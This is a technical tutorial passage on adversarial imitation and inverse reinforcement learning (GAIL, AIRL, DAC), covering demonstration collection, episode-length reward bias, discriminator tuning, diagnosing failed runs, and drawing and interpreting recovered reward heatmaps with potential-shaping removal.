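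### Recording the demonstrations

Published experiments use few demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues used 11 per task, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used four for its main comparison. The example code for AIRL in the imitation library collects at least 60 episodes for a much easier task, balancing a pole. Many benchmark experiments also keep only every 20th step of each demonstration. This makes the test harder, because behavioural cloning competes well with GAIL when given complete trajectories. Outside a benchmark there is no reason to discard those steps.

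Varied demonstrations matter more for recovering a reward than for imitation. A learner can imitate a route from demonstrations of that route alone, but these reveal little about the reward elsewhere. It therefore helps to start the expert from many different states. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that adversarial methods depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and that trying to use fewer makes the problem worse. Mixing good and bad demonstrators is also risky. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that GAIL and AIRL both assume expert demonstrations, so the discriminator treats a beginner's mistakes as behaviour to reward.

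AIRL also needs an expert that sometimes takes the worse action. If the expert does so 1% of the time, f can settle at −4.6 for that action. If it never does, f keeps falling, and its saved value depends on when training stopped. If the expert is a trained program, the person recording it should therefore sample actions from its policy instead of always taking the most likely one.

Adding random noise to a deterministic expert doesn't solve this. If the expert picks a random action 10% of the time, all its mistakes are equally likely, so a harmless mistake looks as bad as a disastrous one. People vary their actions naturally, but not always in the way a soft-optimal expert would. Orsini and colleagues give the example of someone who pauses to think. In that state, doing nothing is by far the most common action, so AIRL would give it a higher advantage than the useful action.

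It is worth setting aside a few demonstrations before training, because they provide a simple test for overfitting later.

### Episode endings and the sign of the reward

In many simulated walking tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Whoever wrote that rule knew that falling is bad, so the ending carries information about the true reward. The learner can pick up this information without learning anything from the demonstrations.

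How it does so depends on the reward formula. Suppose the discriminator can't tell the expert from the learner, so D = 0.5 at every step. Without discounting, the total reward for a short and a long episode is:

| Reward formula | Reward per step | 10-step episode | 100-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 6.93 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.693 | −6.93 | −69.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

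With GAIL's formula, the longer episode gives ten times as much reward, so the learner has an incentive to survive. With log D, it gives ten times as much penalty, so the learner has an incentive to end the episode as soon as possible. Neither incentive depends on what the expert did. The logit is zero at D = 0.5, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so the rewards are mostly negative. At D = 0.25, the logit is −1.10 per step, which totals −11 over 10 steps and −110 over 100, so the learner again has an incentive to end the episode early.

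Kostrikov and colleagues measured how well a policy can do with the survival incentive alone. They trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to stay upright, with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, so training involved no reward learning and no demonstrations. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

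The same incentive does harm when the expert is trying to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an environment with a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes directly from start to middle to goal, while the learner goes back to the start once before finishing. An ideal discriminator gives rewards of 0.693 for moving from start to middle, 0 for going back and 1.099 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because, although the discriminator correctly gives no reward for going back, the learner collects the reward for moving from start to middle twice.

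The simplest solution is to make all episodes the same length. By default, the imitation library does not allow GAIL or AIRL to train on episodes of varying length, and its documentation points to a companion project, seals, which has fixed-length versions of common tasks. Fixed-length episodes don't suit every environment. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for their robot tasks but let the length vary in a set of simplified Atari games, because making it constant made performance much worse.

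For such cases, Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns a reward for what happens after the end. Ordinary code implicitly gives the time after an episode a reward of zero, which is attractive if every step costs something and unattractive if every step pays. DAC changes this in three steps:

1. Add an extra number to every state, which is 0 during the episode and 1 in a special absorbing state that stands for "the episode is over".
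2. Replace the final transition of each finished episode with one into the absorbing state, and add a transition from the absorbing state to itself. Do this for both the demonstrations and the learner's episodes.
3. Train the discriminator on these transitions along with all the others, and include the absorbing state's reward when estimating the value of each action.

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, the learner earns the same reward per step before and after the episode ends, so the timing of the end no longer matters. If the learner falls over too early, it reaches the absorbing state more often than the expert does, and the discriminator lowers the reward there. One could also directly calculate the value of staying in the absorbing state forever, as γ/(1 − γ) times its reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable.

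They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With GAIL's formula and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while DAC learned the task quickly. The 2021 study supports the diagnosis on a larger scale. Without absorbing states, GAIL's formula did much better than the others on tasks where longer episodes meant better behaviour, but this advantage disappeared once absorbing states were added.

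### Choosing the discriminator's inputs

When AIRL is used to recover a reward, g has to be limited to the state, which largely settles whether the classifier should see actions. GAIL can be trained with or without them. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the actions usually did little harm, and it improved results on a door-opening task with human demonstrations. They suspect this was because the people could stop when they had finished, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps and so had to move at a different speed.

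Each additional input gives the discriminator another way to recognise the learner, even if that input is irrelevant to the task. But the reward can't depend on an input that is left out. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a robot-control model with seven billion parameters to imitate a better model at putting an object on a plate. Their final discriminator took only the positions of the arm's eight joints. In one test episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. A discriminator with no information about the object cannot directly penalise that. However, the missing input may not be the main cause, because a comparison method that used the better model's action probabilities reached success and then lost it just as often.

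A single state may also leave out how things are moving. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, gives its discriminator short windows of motion instead of single transitions. For language models, *Right in the Right Way* instead reduces each response to task-specific features before the discriminator processes it. Both choices are sensible for imitation, but they also determine what anyone can later learn from the reward. For example, a reward defined on windows has no single value for each state.

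The inputs also need sensible scales. Orsini and colleagues tried shifting and rescaling every observed quantity to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped in some environments and hurt in others, so it needs testing in each one.

### Keeping the discriminator from winning too easily

Training the policy requires a discriminator that is accurate enough to detect differences but not so accurate that it gives all the learner's behaviour similarly low scores. If one action gets D = 0.001 and a better one gets D = 0.01, GAIL's formula gives them rewards of 0.001 and 0.010, and noise in the value estimates can easily hide that difference.

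In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) applied AIRL to Atari games, whose screens have 28,224 inputs after the usual processing, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. With eight demonstrations per game, standard AIRL adapted to images never did better than random. The team suspected the discriminator was memorising the demonstrations, so they tested it on new episodes from the same expert. Ideally it would mislabel about half of these as the learner's. A higher share means it recognises the particular recordings instead of the expert's behaviour.

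The discriminator's error rate was well above half when it trained on small batches of recent play. Adding samples from earlier versions of the policy reduced the error sharply. On the racing game Enduro, compressing each image into a few numbers reduced it further, but adding the earlier samples improved the policy more, so overfitting was probably not the only problem. With these changes, AIRL came close to the expert's performance on Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. On Enduro, the learner accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars and scored far below the expert's 400 points.

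There are several other ways to restrain the discriminator:

- **A gradient penalty** adds a cost when the discriminator's output changes too steeply between expert and learner samples.
- **Spectral normalisation** rescales the network's weights to limit how quickly its output can change.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off some of the network's inputs and units during training.
- **Weight decay** keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

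Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation worked best overall, with the other three only slightly behind. None of them helped much on the four easiest robot tasks. A single hidden layer worked best on every task, and smaller networks worked better with human demonstrations. Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than for the policy.

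These rankings don't always hold. When Chirra and colleagues used the 2021 study's regulariser settings for GAIL on three simplified Atari games, GAIL did best with no regulariser, at 0.85 on a scale where the expert scores 1. Spectral normalisation brought it down to 0.32.

A penalty on steep changes can also distort the recovered reward in a way that policy scores don't capture. In the four-cell row, the true reward jumps from 0 in cell 3 to 1 in cell 4, but the penalty pushes the recovered reward towards a gentle slope. It is therefore worth training again with a weaker penalty before interpreting a smooth reward, to see whether the slope remains.

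The number of discriminator updates also matters. The imitation library makes two per round by default. The 2021 study found that one per policy update was enough, though two helped slightly on the hand-manipulation tasks. Work on large generative models in 2026 keeps the same basic balance but starts by training the discriminator alone. *Right in the Right Way* does this for the first 20 steps, uses a learning rate of 0.0000005, and mixes recent and older model outputs so that the discriminator can still detect earlier failures. *FAIL* (2026), an image-generation method, also freezes the policy at first so that the early rewards are informative.

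### Choosing the policy optimiser

On-policy methods such as TRPO and PPO learn from data the current policy has just collected. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 store past experience and reuse it many times. In Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison, using PPO instead of TRPO cut GAIL's environment steps from 25 million to about 10 million. DAC, which uses TD3, needed about a tenth as many steps as GAIL on average. In the 2021 study, PPO was also far less efficient than three off-policy methods, which were about equally good.

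This saving has a drawback for anyone interested in the reward, because an off-policy discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far instead of with the current one. Correcting for this requires probability ratios that are hard to estimate, so Kostrikov and colleagues left the correction out, and the method still imitated well. They did recompute the reward with the latest discriminator each time they reused a stored step, because the old reward would be out of date.

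AIRL has an additional difficulty because its discriminator formula contains the current policy's probability of each action. If an early policy took an action that the current policy would take only once in 1,000 times, then with f = 0 the formula gives D = 1/(1 + 0.001) = 0.999. The discriminator therefore labels the learner's own old action as almost certainly the expert's, and has to distort f to correct the error. This probably explains why Orsini and colleagues found that the log π term hurt SAC. PPO avoids most of the problem and is the safer starting point for AIRL when simulation takes little compute, although this does not settle which optimiser gives the more transferable reward.

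With any optimiser, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. *Stage Light is Sequence²* (2026), which uses AIRL to control stage lighting, explains that if the scale of the reward drifts faster than the critic (the network that estimates future reward) can adapt, the policy gets misleading updates and behaves worse, which then degrades the discriminator's training data. Tucker and colleagues kept the scale steady by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation after each discriminator update. Subtracting the mean is harmless only when episodes have equal length, because otherwise shifting every step's reward by a constant brings back the incentive to prolong episodes or end them early.

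Two common shortcuts help little. Starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning had little benefit in the 2021 study because the untrained critic and discriminator quickly ruined the policy. Adding expert steps to the policy's own training data also brought only small gains and sometimes made results worse, though *FAIL* still relies on it for images.

Discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all the 2021 tasks. However, choosing the one that gives the best imitation can distort the recovered reward, because a discount factor lower than the expert's adds part of the value function to the reward.

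### A reward formula found by automated search

The reward formula itself was long a choice between a few options that people had derived by hand. Orsini and colleagues found that the logit worked best with demonstrations from trained programs and GAIL's −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones, although they had only two tasks with human data. The S-shaped curve from Chirra and colleagues' automated search is

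r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the discriminator's logit. At D = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, it gives 0.675, 0.25 and 0.025. At the lowest of these, it pays less than a tenth of what GAIL's formula does.

Chirra and colleagues think the reward at low logits matters most. Most of the learner's logits during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail of near-random behaviour around −2. At −2, GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.127 per step, while the new one gives 0.002. Policies trained with the new formula also became more decisive, like policies trained on the true reward. Two simpler S-shaped curves that give more reward at low logits did worse, which supports this explanation. A second search on the same game found similar shapes, and the formula also beat GAIL with a policy optimiser that the search had not used.

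The formula's advantage depends on the rest of the set-up. Averaged over three games, it beat GAIL under three of five regularisation settings and lost under the other two, including the one with no regulariser. Its reward is also always positive, so the learner still has an incentive to survive. At D = 0.5, a 10-step episode earns 2.5 and a 100-step episode earns 25. The search used a game with episodes of varying length, so some of the formula's success there may come from this incentive.

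### Signs of a failed run

A single score rarely shows why a run failed. The most useful records are the discriminator's accuracy, measured separately on the learner's samples, the training demonstrations and the held-out demonstrations, along with episode length and the learner's behaviour.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 100% and no improvement | The discriminator is too strong, or one input gives the learner away | Fewer updates, a lower learning rate, and removing suspicious inputs |
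| Accuracy near 50% but poor behaviour | The discriminator is too weak, or its inputs leave out the task | Train a new classifier on saved samples and see whether it does better |
| Good accuracy on training demonstrations, poor on held-out ones | Overfitting | More learner samples, a smaller network or a regulariser |
| Moderate accuracy and no improvement | The policy isn't learning from the reward | Train the same policy on a known reward |
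| Reward rises or falls with the size of the action | The expert and learner have different action limits | Give both the same limits |
| Reward rises or falls with time in the episode | Episode lengths differ, or the state includes a clock | Equalise the lengths or remove the clock |

Zhu and Wang's project went through several of these failures. In their first version, the discriminator took states and actions as input and was updated 100 times per round. Its accuracy reached 99.8% within a few steps, while the robot's success rate stayed at about 25%, roughly where it started. Reducing the updates to eight per round and softening the training labels lowered accuracy to 70–80%, which looks healthier, but the success rate still didn't improve. Changing the inputs to joint positions and adding regularisation didn't help either.

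The success rate finally improved after the policy's learning rate was raised from 0.000002 to 0.00005. It rose from 26.2% to 68.8% with the same discriminator recipe, and making four passes over each batch of data later brought it to 76.6%. The runs differed in length and covered only one task, so they don't prove that the learning rate was responsible. But the comparison method, which had no discriminator, also barely improved at the low rate, which suggests that the problem was in the policy optimiser. The imitation library has a debugging option for this situation that trains the policy on the environment's true reward. If the policy can't learn even then, adjusting the discriminator won't help.

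Discriminator accuracy near 50% is in theory a sign of success, but a failed run can also produce it. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. Both stayed stable, but the learner mostly drifted passively towards the centre of the board.

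The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the learner used its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A one-line rule about speed could have told the two players apart almost every time, so the low accuracy can't mean that the learner had matched the expert. The accuracy may have been low because the team paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples passed 75%. Sohm and colleagues also point out that the discriminator may have relied on the size of the actions alone, in which case its reward would reflect the speed limits more than the game. Plotting the reward against action size, with the state held fixed, would test this directly.

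The corresponding test for time is to plot the reward against the step number. If demonstrations end after 100 steps and the learner's episodes last 200, every step after the 100th comes from the learner. A discriminator that receives the step number as input can then give all of those steps a low reward, whatever the learner is doing.

A run can look successful even when the learned reward has contributed nothing. Zhu and Wang replaced the discriminator's output with random noise, and the success rate during training still peaked at 42%, up from 26% at the start. Training success fluctuates, so a long run can reach a high peak by chance. Control runs with random rewards and with a constant reward help guard against this. The learned reward should beat both on a separate set of test episodes.

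## Drawing the recovered reward as a heatmap and reading it

A reward heatmap plots states or transitions in space and colours each by its reward. Drawing one for a small grid takes a few lines of code, but reading it is harder because a single AIRL run produces several functions that give plausible heatmaps, and only one of them estimates the reward.

### The four-cell row, drawn four ways

Each line of the table is a heatmap of the four-cell row, with numbers in place of colours. The values assume an ideal training run, and those of g and h are correct up to a constant.

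| Function | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h, the soft value | 10.23 | 10.87 | 11.84 | 13.01 |
| f, the advantage, for moving right | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| f for moving left | −1.02 | −1.66 | −2.06 | −1.35 |
| f averaged over the expert's actions | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| GAIL's reward after convergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

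Only the map of g singles out cell 4. The map of h is also brightest there, but it brightens steadily from the left, so anyone who mistook h for the reward would conclude that the expert is rewarded for every step closer to cell 4.

The advantage has two values in each cell, so a map with one colour per cell needs a rule for combining them. Two simple averages give different maps, and neither makes the goal the brightest cell. Weighting the values by the expert's action probabilities gives minus the entropy of the expert's policy, because f is the logarithm of those probabilities. That map shows how decisive the expert is, and it is brightest at cell 3, next to the goal. An unweighted average gives −0.73, −0.94, −1.10 and −0.83, which makes cell 3 the darkest and cell 1, the farthest from the goal, the brightest.

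Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, avoided this kind of confusion by drawing each function separately. They tracked nematode worms on plates with a temperature gradient and applied a different IRL method to the tracks. Their maps have temperature and its rate of change as axes, because a worm can't know its position on the plate. For worms raised with food at 20°C, they drew the value, its exponential (called desirability) and the reward. They interpret the reward map as the worms' preferences and the desirability map as their strategy. The desirability map peaks where the temperature is 20°C and not changing. It also has a diagonal band, which favours warming up in cold places and cooling down in hot ones. This band describes how the worms get to 20°C rather than what they like.

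### From a trained network to a picture

The drawing procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the function and name it on the figure. For AIRL with a state-only reward, this is g.
2. Evaluate it in every state. If it also depends on the action or the next state, evaluate it for every possible transition.
3. Subtract the mean over the states that the expert visited.
4. Set the colour limits by hand, and use the same limits for all the maps in a comparison.
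5. Grey out the states that the training data never covered.
6. Train again with other random seeds, and draw the average and the spread.

Subtracting a constant from the recovered reward is safe because the demonstrations don't determine the reward's constant offset. Fu and colleagues did this to give the maps they compared the same mean. The sign of the reward on such a map is therefore meaningless, and a colour scale that switches from blue to red at zero can suggest punishments that don't exist.

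The constant can also distort numbers printed beside a map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) shows the true and recovered rewards for a 16 × 16 grid side by side, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. This is more informative than the pictures alone, but cosine similarity changes when a constant is added. Adding 1 to every cell of the four-cell row lowers its similarity to the original from 1 to 0.76, although the expert would behave as before. Subtracting the mean from both rewards before computing the similarity avoids the problem.

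Some environments need more than one constant. According to *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a documentation page for the software library econirl, parts of an environment that aren't sufficiently connected can each have their own. In the ring of four cells, where the agent always alternates between odd and even cells, the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.9, −1, 0.9, 0 lead to the same behaviour. Their maps still look very different after we subtract the overall mean. If we instead subtract the odd cells' mean from the odd cells and the even cells' mean from the even cells, both become 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5. This map keeps everything the demonstrations can determine, but the colour of an odd cell can't be compared with that of an even one.

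Plotting software usually sets the colour limits to the lowest and highest values. A GAIL discriminator whose rewards range only from 0.692 to 0.694 then gets as much contrast as a real reward. A single extreme value can also hide real differences. If one unvisited cell has a value of 50, the difference between 0 and 1 takes up only 2% of the scale, and the goal no longer stands out. Setting the limits from the visited cells and using a separate colour for values outside them prevents an extreme value in an unvisited cell from doing this.

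Dividing each map by its standard deviation as well discards information, because the assumption of a soft-optimal expert fixes the scale of the reward. It also magnifies the noise in a map that ought to be flat.

### Masking and uncertainty

A good mask distinguishes two kinds of cell that the expert never visited. If the learner never visited the cell either, the network's output there is extrapolation, and the cell should be grey. If the learner did visit it, the discriminator had training data there, but all of it was labelled "learner", and the output of an unrestrained discriminator keeps falling as training continues. A dark cell of this kind shows that the expert stayed away, but how dark it is depends partly on when training stopped. Hatching these cells separates them from the ones the expert visited. Any cut-off for "visited" is somewhat arbitrary, so it is worth drawing the map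 with two different cut-offs.

Instead of using a mask, one can estimate how uncertain each value is. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a mean and a variance for the reward of every state-action pair and displays both. On a 10 × 10 grid with two demonstrations, the uncertainty was low along the expert's path, but the reward remained undetermined in large regions. Ratings of whole trajectories reliably identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings.

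The label on a variance map should also say whether the variance represents uncertainty about the reward or variation in the reward itself. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a distribution for each reward, but they use it to describe rewards that vary, such as those of a robot handling fragile objects. More demonstrations would reduce the uncertainty but not the variation.

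### How much two runs differ

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, trained standard AIRL several times on the same recordings of people playing two road games. In the street-crossing game, the rewards from different runs had correlations of 0.84 to 0.85, averaged over the 52 participants. In the highway-overtaking game, with 47 participants, the correlation was 0.83. At a correlation of 0.85, about 28% of the variation in one run's reward is unrelated to the other's. These figures cover only states that the participants visited, and rewards in unvisited states probably agree no better.

 

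Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. A feature that appears in only one run out of five is probably an accident of that run, but one that appears in all five may still be wrong, because the runs share the same demonstrations, network design and discount factor. Centring the maps before averaging them removes the constant offset, which may differ between runs.

The heatmap also depends on when training stops. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) point out in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that a discriminator is repeatedly retrained on the latest policy and can lose its ability to recognise earlier ones. By the end of training, it may give wrong rewards to the behaviour of an early policy. They therefore combine discriminators saved throughout training. Fu and colleagues noticed the same problem and trained their discriminator on samples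 from the previous 20 iterations to reduce it. Drawing a heatmap from each of several late checkpoints shows whether the map has stopped changing.

### One colour for staying, four for leaving

A state-only reward needs one colour per cell. For rewards that depend on the move, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) divides each grid cell into five parts. A circle in the centre shows the reward for staying, and four triangles around it show the rewards for leaving in each direction. The paper uses this layout to compare heatmaps before and after simplifying the reward.

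The four-cell row shows why it helps to give each move its own colour. When its reward is shaped with a potential of 10 in cell 4, the triangle for moving from cell 3 to cell 4 is bright (9), the triangle for moving back is dark (−9), and all the others are 0. Such pairs, facing each other across a border, are typical of potential shaping. If each cell instead had one colour, averaged over its two moves, cell 3 would get 4.5 and cell 4 would get −4.5, making the expert's goal the darkest cell in the row.

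If the five parts within each square are the same colour, the reward is state-only and the simpler layout is enough. It also helps to check whether the code assigns the reward for leaving a state or for arriving in one. A reward for arriving in cell 4 colours a triangle in cell 3, and a reader could easily mistake cell 3 for the goal.

### Slicing a continuous space

When a continuous state has two coordinates, the heatmap can be drawn by evaluating the reward on a fine grid of points. With more coordinates, two can vary while the others stay fixed, for example at their average in the demonstrations. The fixed values can greatly change the heatmap. A walking robot's reward as a function of position, for example, may look quite different at rest and at full speed. Some slices also contain combinations of values that never occur, so the mask has to account for all the coordinates, including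 the fixed ones.

Another option is to group states that actually occurred. A state in Kim and colleagues' street-crossing game consists of 113 numbers. They sorted the states into ten groups by the part of the road and how close the cars were, and plotted how strongly the reward favoured pressing "up" over doing nothing. It favoured "up" in all ten groups, while the participants more often did nothing in six of them, so the plot showed more than behaviour. One explanation is that people want to get across but wait because of what might happen next. The reward depends on the action, though, so AIRL can't fully separate it from shaping. Grouping also mixes in other differences between the groups, such as the participant's speed.

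For mountain car, in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, Jenner and Gleave instead plot the reward over time during expert episodes. This avoids impossible states but leaves out states the expert didn't visit. For images, researchers use saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the reward.

Coverage affects how readable a slice is. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023), which obtains its rewards by a different method, uses maze data whose original start and goal positions lay only at whole-number coordinates. Spreading them evenly made the heatmaps easier to interpret but didn't affect performance. The paper also checks whether the brightest point, after slight smoothing, lies within one cell of the true goal, across 160 combinations of maze, goal and seed. This check works well for tasks with a single goal, but it doesn't test the rest of the map.

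### What common patterns can mean

A heatmap that slopes up towards a goal looks like a value function, so the first thing to suspect is that some of the value has ended up in the reward. This can happen because of a discount factor set too low, leftover shaping, or a gradient penalty on the discriminator. But the expert's true reward may also increase closer to the goal.

*Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a worked example in the `imitation` library's documentation, shows that behaviour may reveal little about the true reward. It uses a 4 × 7 grid where only the top row has positive rewards and a wind pushes the agent upwards with probability 0.3 at every step. The learned reward for cells below the top row is almost as high as for the top row, because the wind will soon carry the agent there. The learned reward map looks quite different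 from the true one, yet the resulting policy visits the states almost exactly as often as the expert does, and both have an average return of about 325.

Walls can help distinguish value from reward. Value depends on the distance the agent has to travel, so it can change sharply across a wall, while a reward for straight-line closeness doesn't. Drawing h next to g also helps, since a close resemblance suggests that AIRL hasn't separated the two.

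A bright trail along the expert's path often reflects where the expert went more than the expert's goal. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) trained AIRL on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square, each five steps long. The heatmap of g showed a bright X along the four routes and uniformly low values elsewhere. Its highest point was only 0.04 from the goal, so the peak was informative even though the values around it weren't.

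Szot and colleagues' method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations. The resulting reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal. New policies that started elsewhere ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal with this reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. The AIRL figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.78 over three seeds, and three times as much training reduced it to 0.08. The bowl is easier to learn from, but it also has the shape of a value function, so it isn't necessarily a better description of the expert's goal.

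Sometimes the expert does prefer a particular path. Recording demonstrations from new starting points helps to test this, because an expert who prefers the path should return to it. If the trail in the heatmap only reflects where the expert has been, it will gain new branches.

A checkerboard pattern in the heatmap may be real, or it may be a part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined when every move leads to a neighbouring cell. If it is undetermined, training runs with different seeds can produce checkerboards of different strengths or swap the light and dark squares. Subtracting the mean of each set of squares from that set removes the undetermined part.

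The simplest cause of a flat map is a colour scale stretched by one extreme value. Printing the lowest and highest values next to the map rules this out. The expert may also be indifferent, or the map may show a converged GAIL discriminator. It could also show AIRL's training reward, f − log π, instead of the intended g. That reward is zero everywhere at convergence.

**Bright corners that nobody visited** usually come from extrapolation. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree where the expert always turns left and only the leftmost endpoint has a reward. The learned reward can also assign a 1 to some other endpoint, and training won't correct this until the learner reaches that endpoint. A tree with 20 levels of two-way choices has over a million endpoints.

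A new policy trained on the finished reward may head for such a corner. But the expert might also value the corner and be unable to reach it from its usual starting points. Demonstrations that start in the corner would show whether the expert values it, because the expert would either stay or leave.

### The two heatmaps in the AIRL paper

Fu and colleagues published two sets of reward plots that later work often takes as a model. The first set comes from their 16-state random environments and shows the true reward and two rewards that AIRL recovered, one with a state-only g and one with a g that also depends on the action. Only the state-only map looks like the true one. In these plots, white means 0 and dark blue means 1.

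This is a good comparison because the true reward is beside the recovered ones and all three have the same mean. But an error of 0.05 is hard to see on a scale from white to dark blue, and the figure doesn't show the variation between seeds or the results for other random environments. Fu and colleagues identify the third picture as a shaped advantage, but a failed run could look just as irregular. A fourth panel with the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities would have let readers check the identification.

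The second plot shows the reward learned in a small maze where the agent must go around a wall, with the start and goal marked. According to the caption, the reward has little shaping, meaning the map doesn't appear to guide the agent along the route around the wall. This matters because Fu and colleagues later moved the opening to the other side.

However, according to their appendix, g was a linear function in the continuous tasks, while h was a neural network. If the inputs to g were the agent's coordinates, its map could only be an evenly tilted plane. It could not show a trail around the wall or a jump across it, regardless of the demonstrations, so the absence of visible shaping would partly reflect the choice of function. Such a plane is also brightest at an edge of the map, even if the goal is in the interior. A linear reward can also lower the policy's return when the true reward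 has another shape. In `imitation`'s windy grid, a policy trained on a linear reward had an average return of 116, compared with 325 for a policy trained on a reward network with one hidden layer.

The maze plot also shows a single learned reward, although the scores in the paper are averages over five runs. No map of the true reward or of the places the agent visited accompanies it, so a reader can't tell which parts of the plot are based on data. The policies that Fu and colleagues retrained in the altered maze are stronger evidence than the plot that the reward was useful.

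## Removing potential shaping before looking at the reward

A heatmap of the right function can still be unreadable, because the reward behind it may contain potential shaping. Take a potential that rises steadily towards the goal of the four-cell row, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward gives:

| Cell | True reward, either move | Shaped reward for moving right | Shaped reward for moving left |
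|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The brightest move is now the one out of cell 1, the cell farthest from the goal. The reward for moving right falls on the way to the goal, even though the potential rises, because a step right from cell i adds 0.9(i + 1) − i, or 0.9 − 0.1i. The discount takes away more as the potential grows. A map with one colour per cell, averaged over the two moves, is also brightest at cell 1. The optimal policy is the same, and a soft-optimal expert still moves right with probability 0.64, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.74.

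### Searching for the most readable equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave propose simplifying the reward before drawing it, which they call preprocessing. Among all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by potential shaping, they search for the one that is easiest to read:

minimise J(r′) over Φ, where r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

J is a cost that stands in for "hard to read". No formula captures readability in general, so they suggest trying several costs and showing the user all the results. They test two:

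- **Sparsity:** J(r) = the average of f( r(s,a,s′) ) over transitions.
- **Smoothness:** J(r) = the average of f( r(s,a,s′) − r(s′,a′,s″) ) over pairs of consecutive transitions.

In both the sparsity and smoothness objectives, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). A sparse reward is easy to read because most of the map is blank, and a smooth one lets the reader follow a trend without checking every step. Counting non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no useful gradient, and noise makes almost every value in a learned reward non-zero.

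We can undo the shaping in the row by hand if we guess that most moves have a true reward of zero. Let Φ now be the correction we want. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent there, so −0.1 + 0.9Φ(1) − Φ(1) = 0, which gives Φ(1) = −1. Moving right from cell 1 gives 0.8 + 0.9Φ(2) + 1 = 0, so Φ(2) = −2. Similarly, moving right from cell 2 gives Φ(3) = −3. With these values, the corrected rewards for moving left from cells 2 and 3 are also zero, which supports the guess because we didn't use those moves to find Φ.

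Only Φ(4) remains, and no value makes the last three rewards all zero. With Φ(4) = −4, we get back the true reward, which is 0 for entering cell 4, 1 for staying and 1 for leaving. But Φ(4) = −3 gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 1.8 instead of 2. The sparsity cost with f(x) = |x| is therefore lower when the reward is 0.9 for arriving in cell 4 than when it is 1 for being there. The two are nearly equivalent, since a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now. But on the map, the triangle in cell 3 that points at cell 4 shows a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.

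A computer can minimize the total of |r′| by gradient descent, starting from Φ = 0. The slope of the total with respect to Φ(s) is 0.9 × (P_in − N_in) − (P_out − N_out), where P and N count the moves into or out of s with positive and negative reward. For the shaped row, the slope is −1.8 in cell 1, 0 in cells 2 and 3, and 1.8 in cell 4. The first step therefore raises Φ in cell 1 and lowers it in cell 4, which starts to flatten the potential we added. With a step size of 0.1, the total falls from 5.4 to 4.75.

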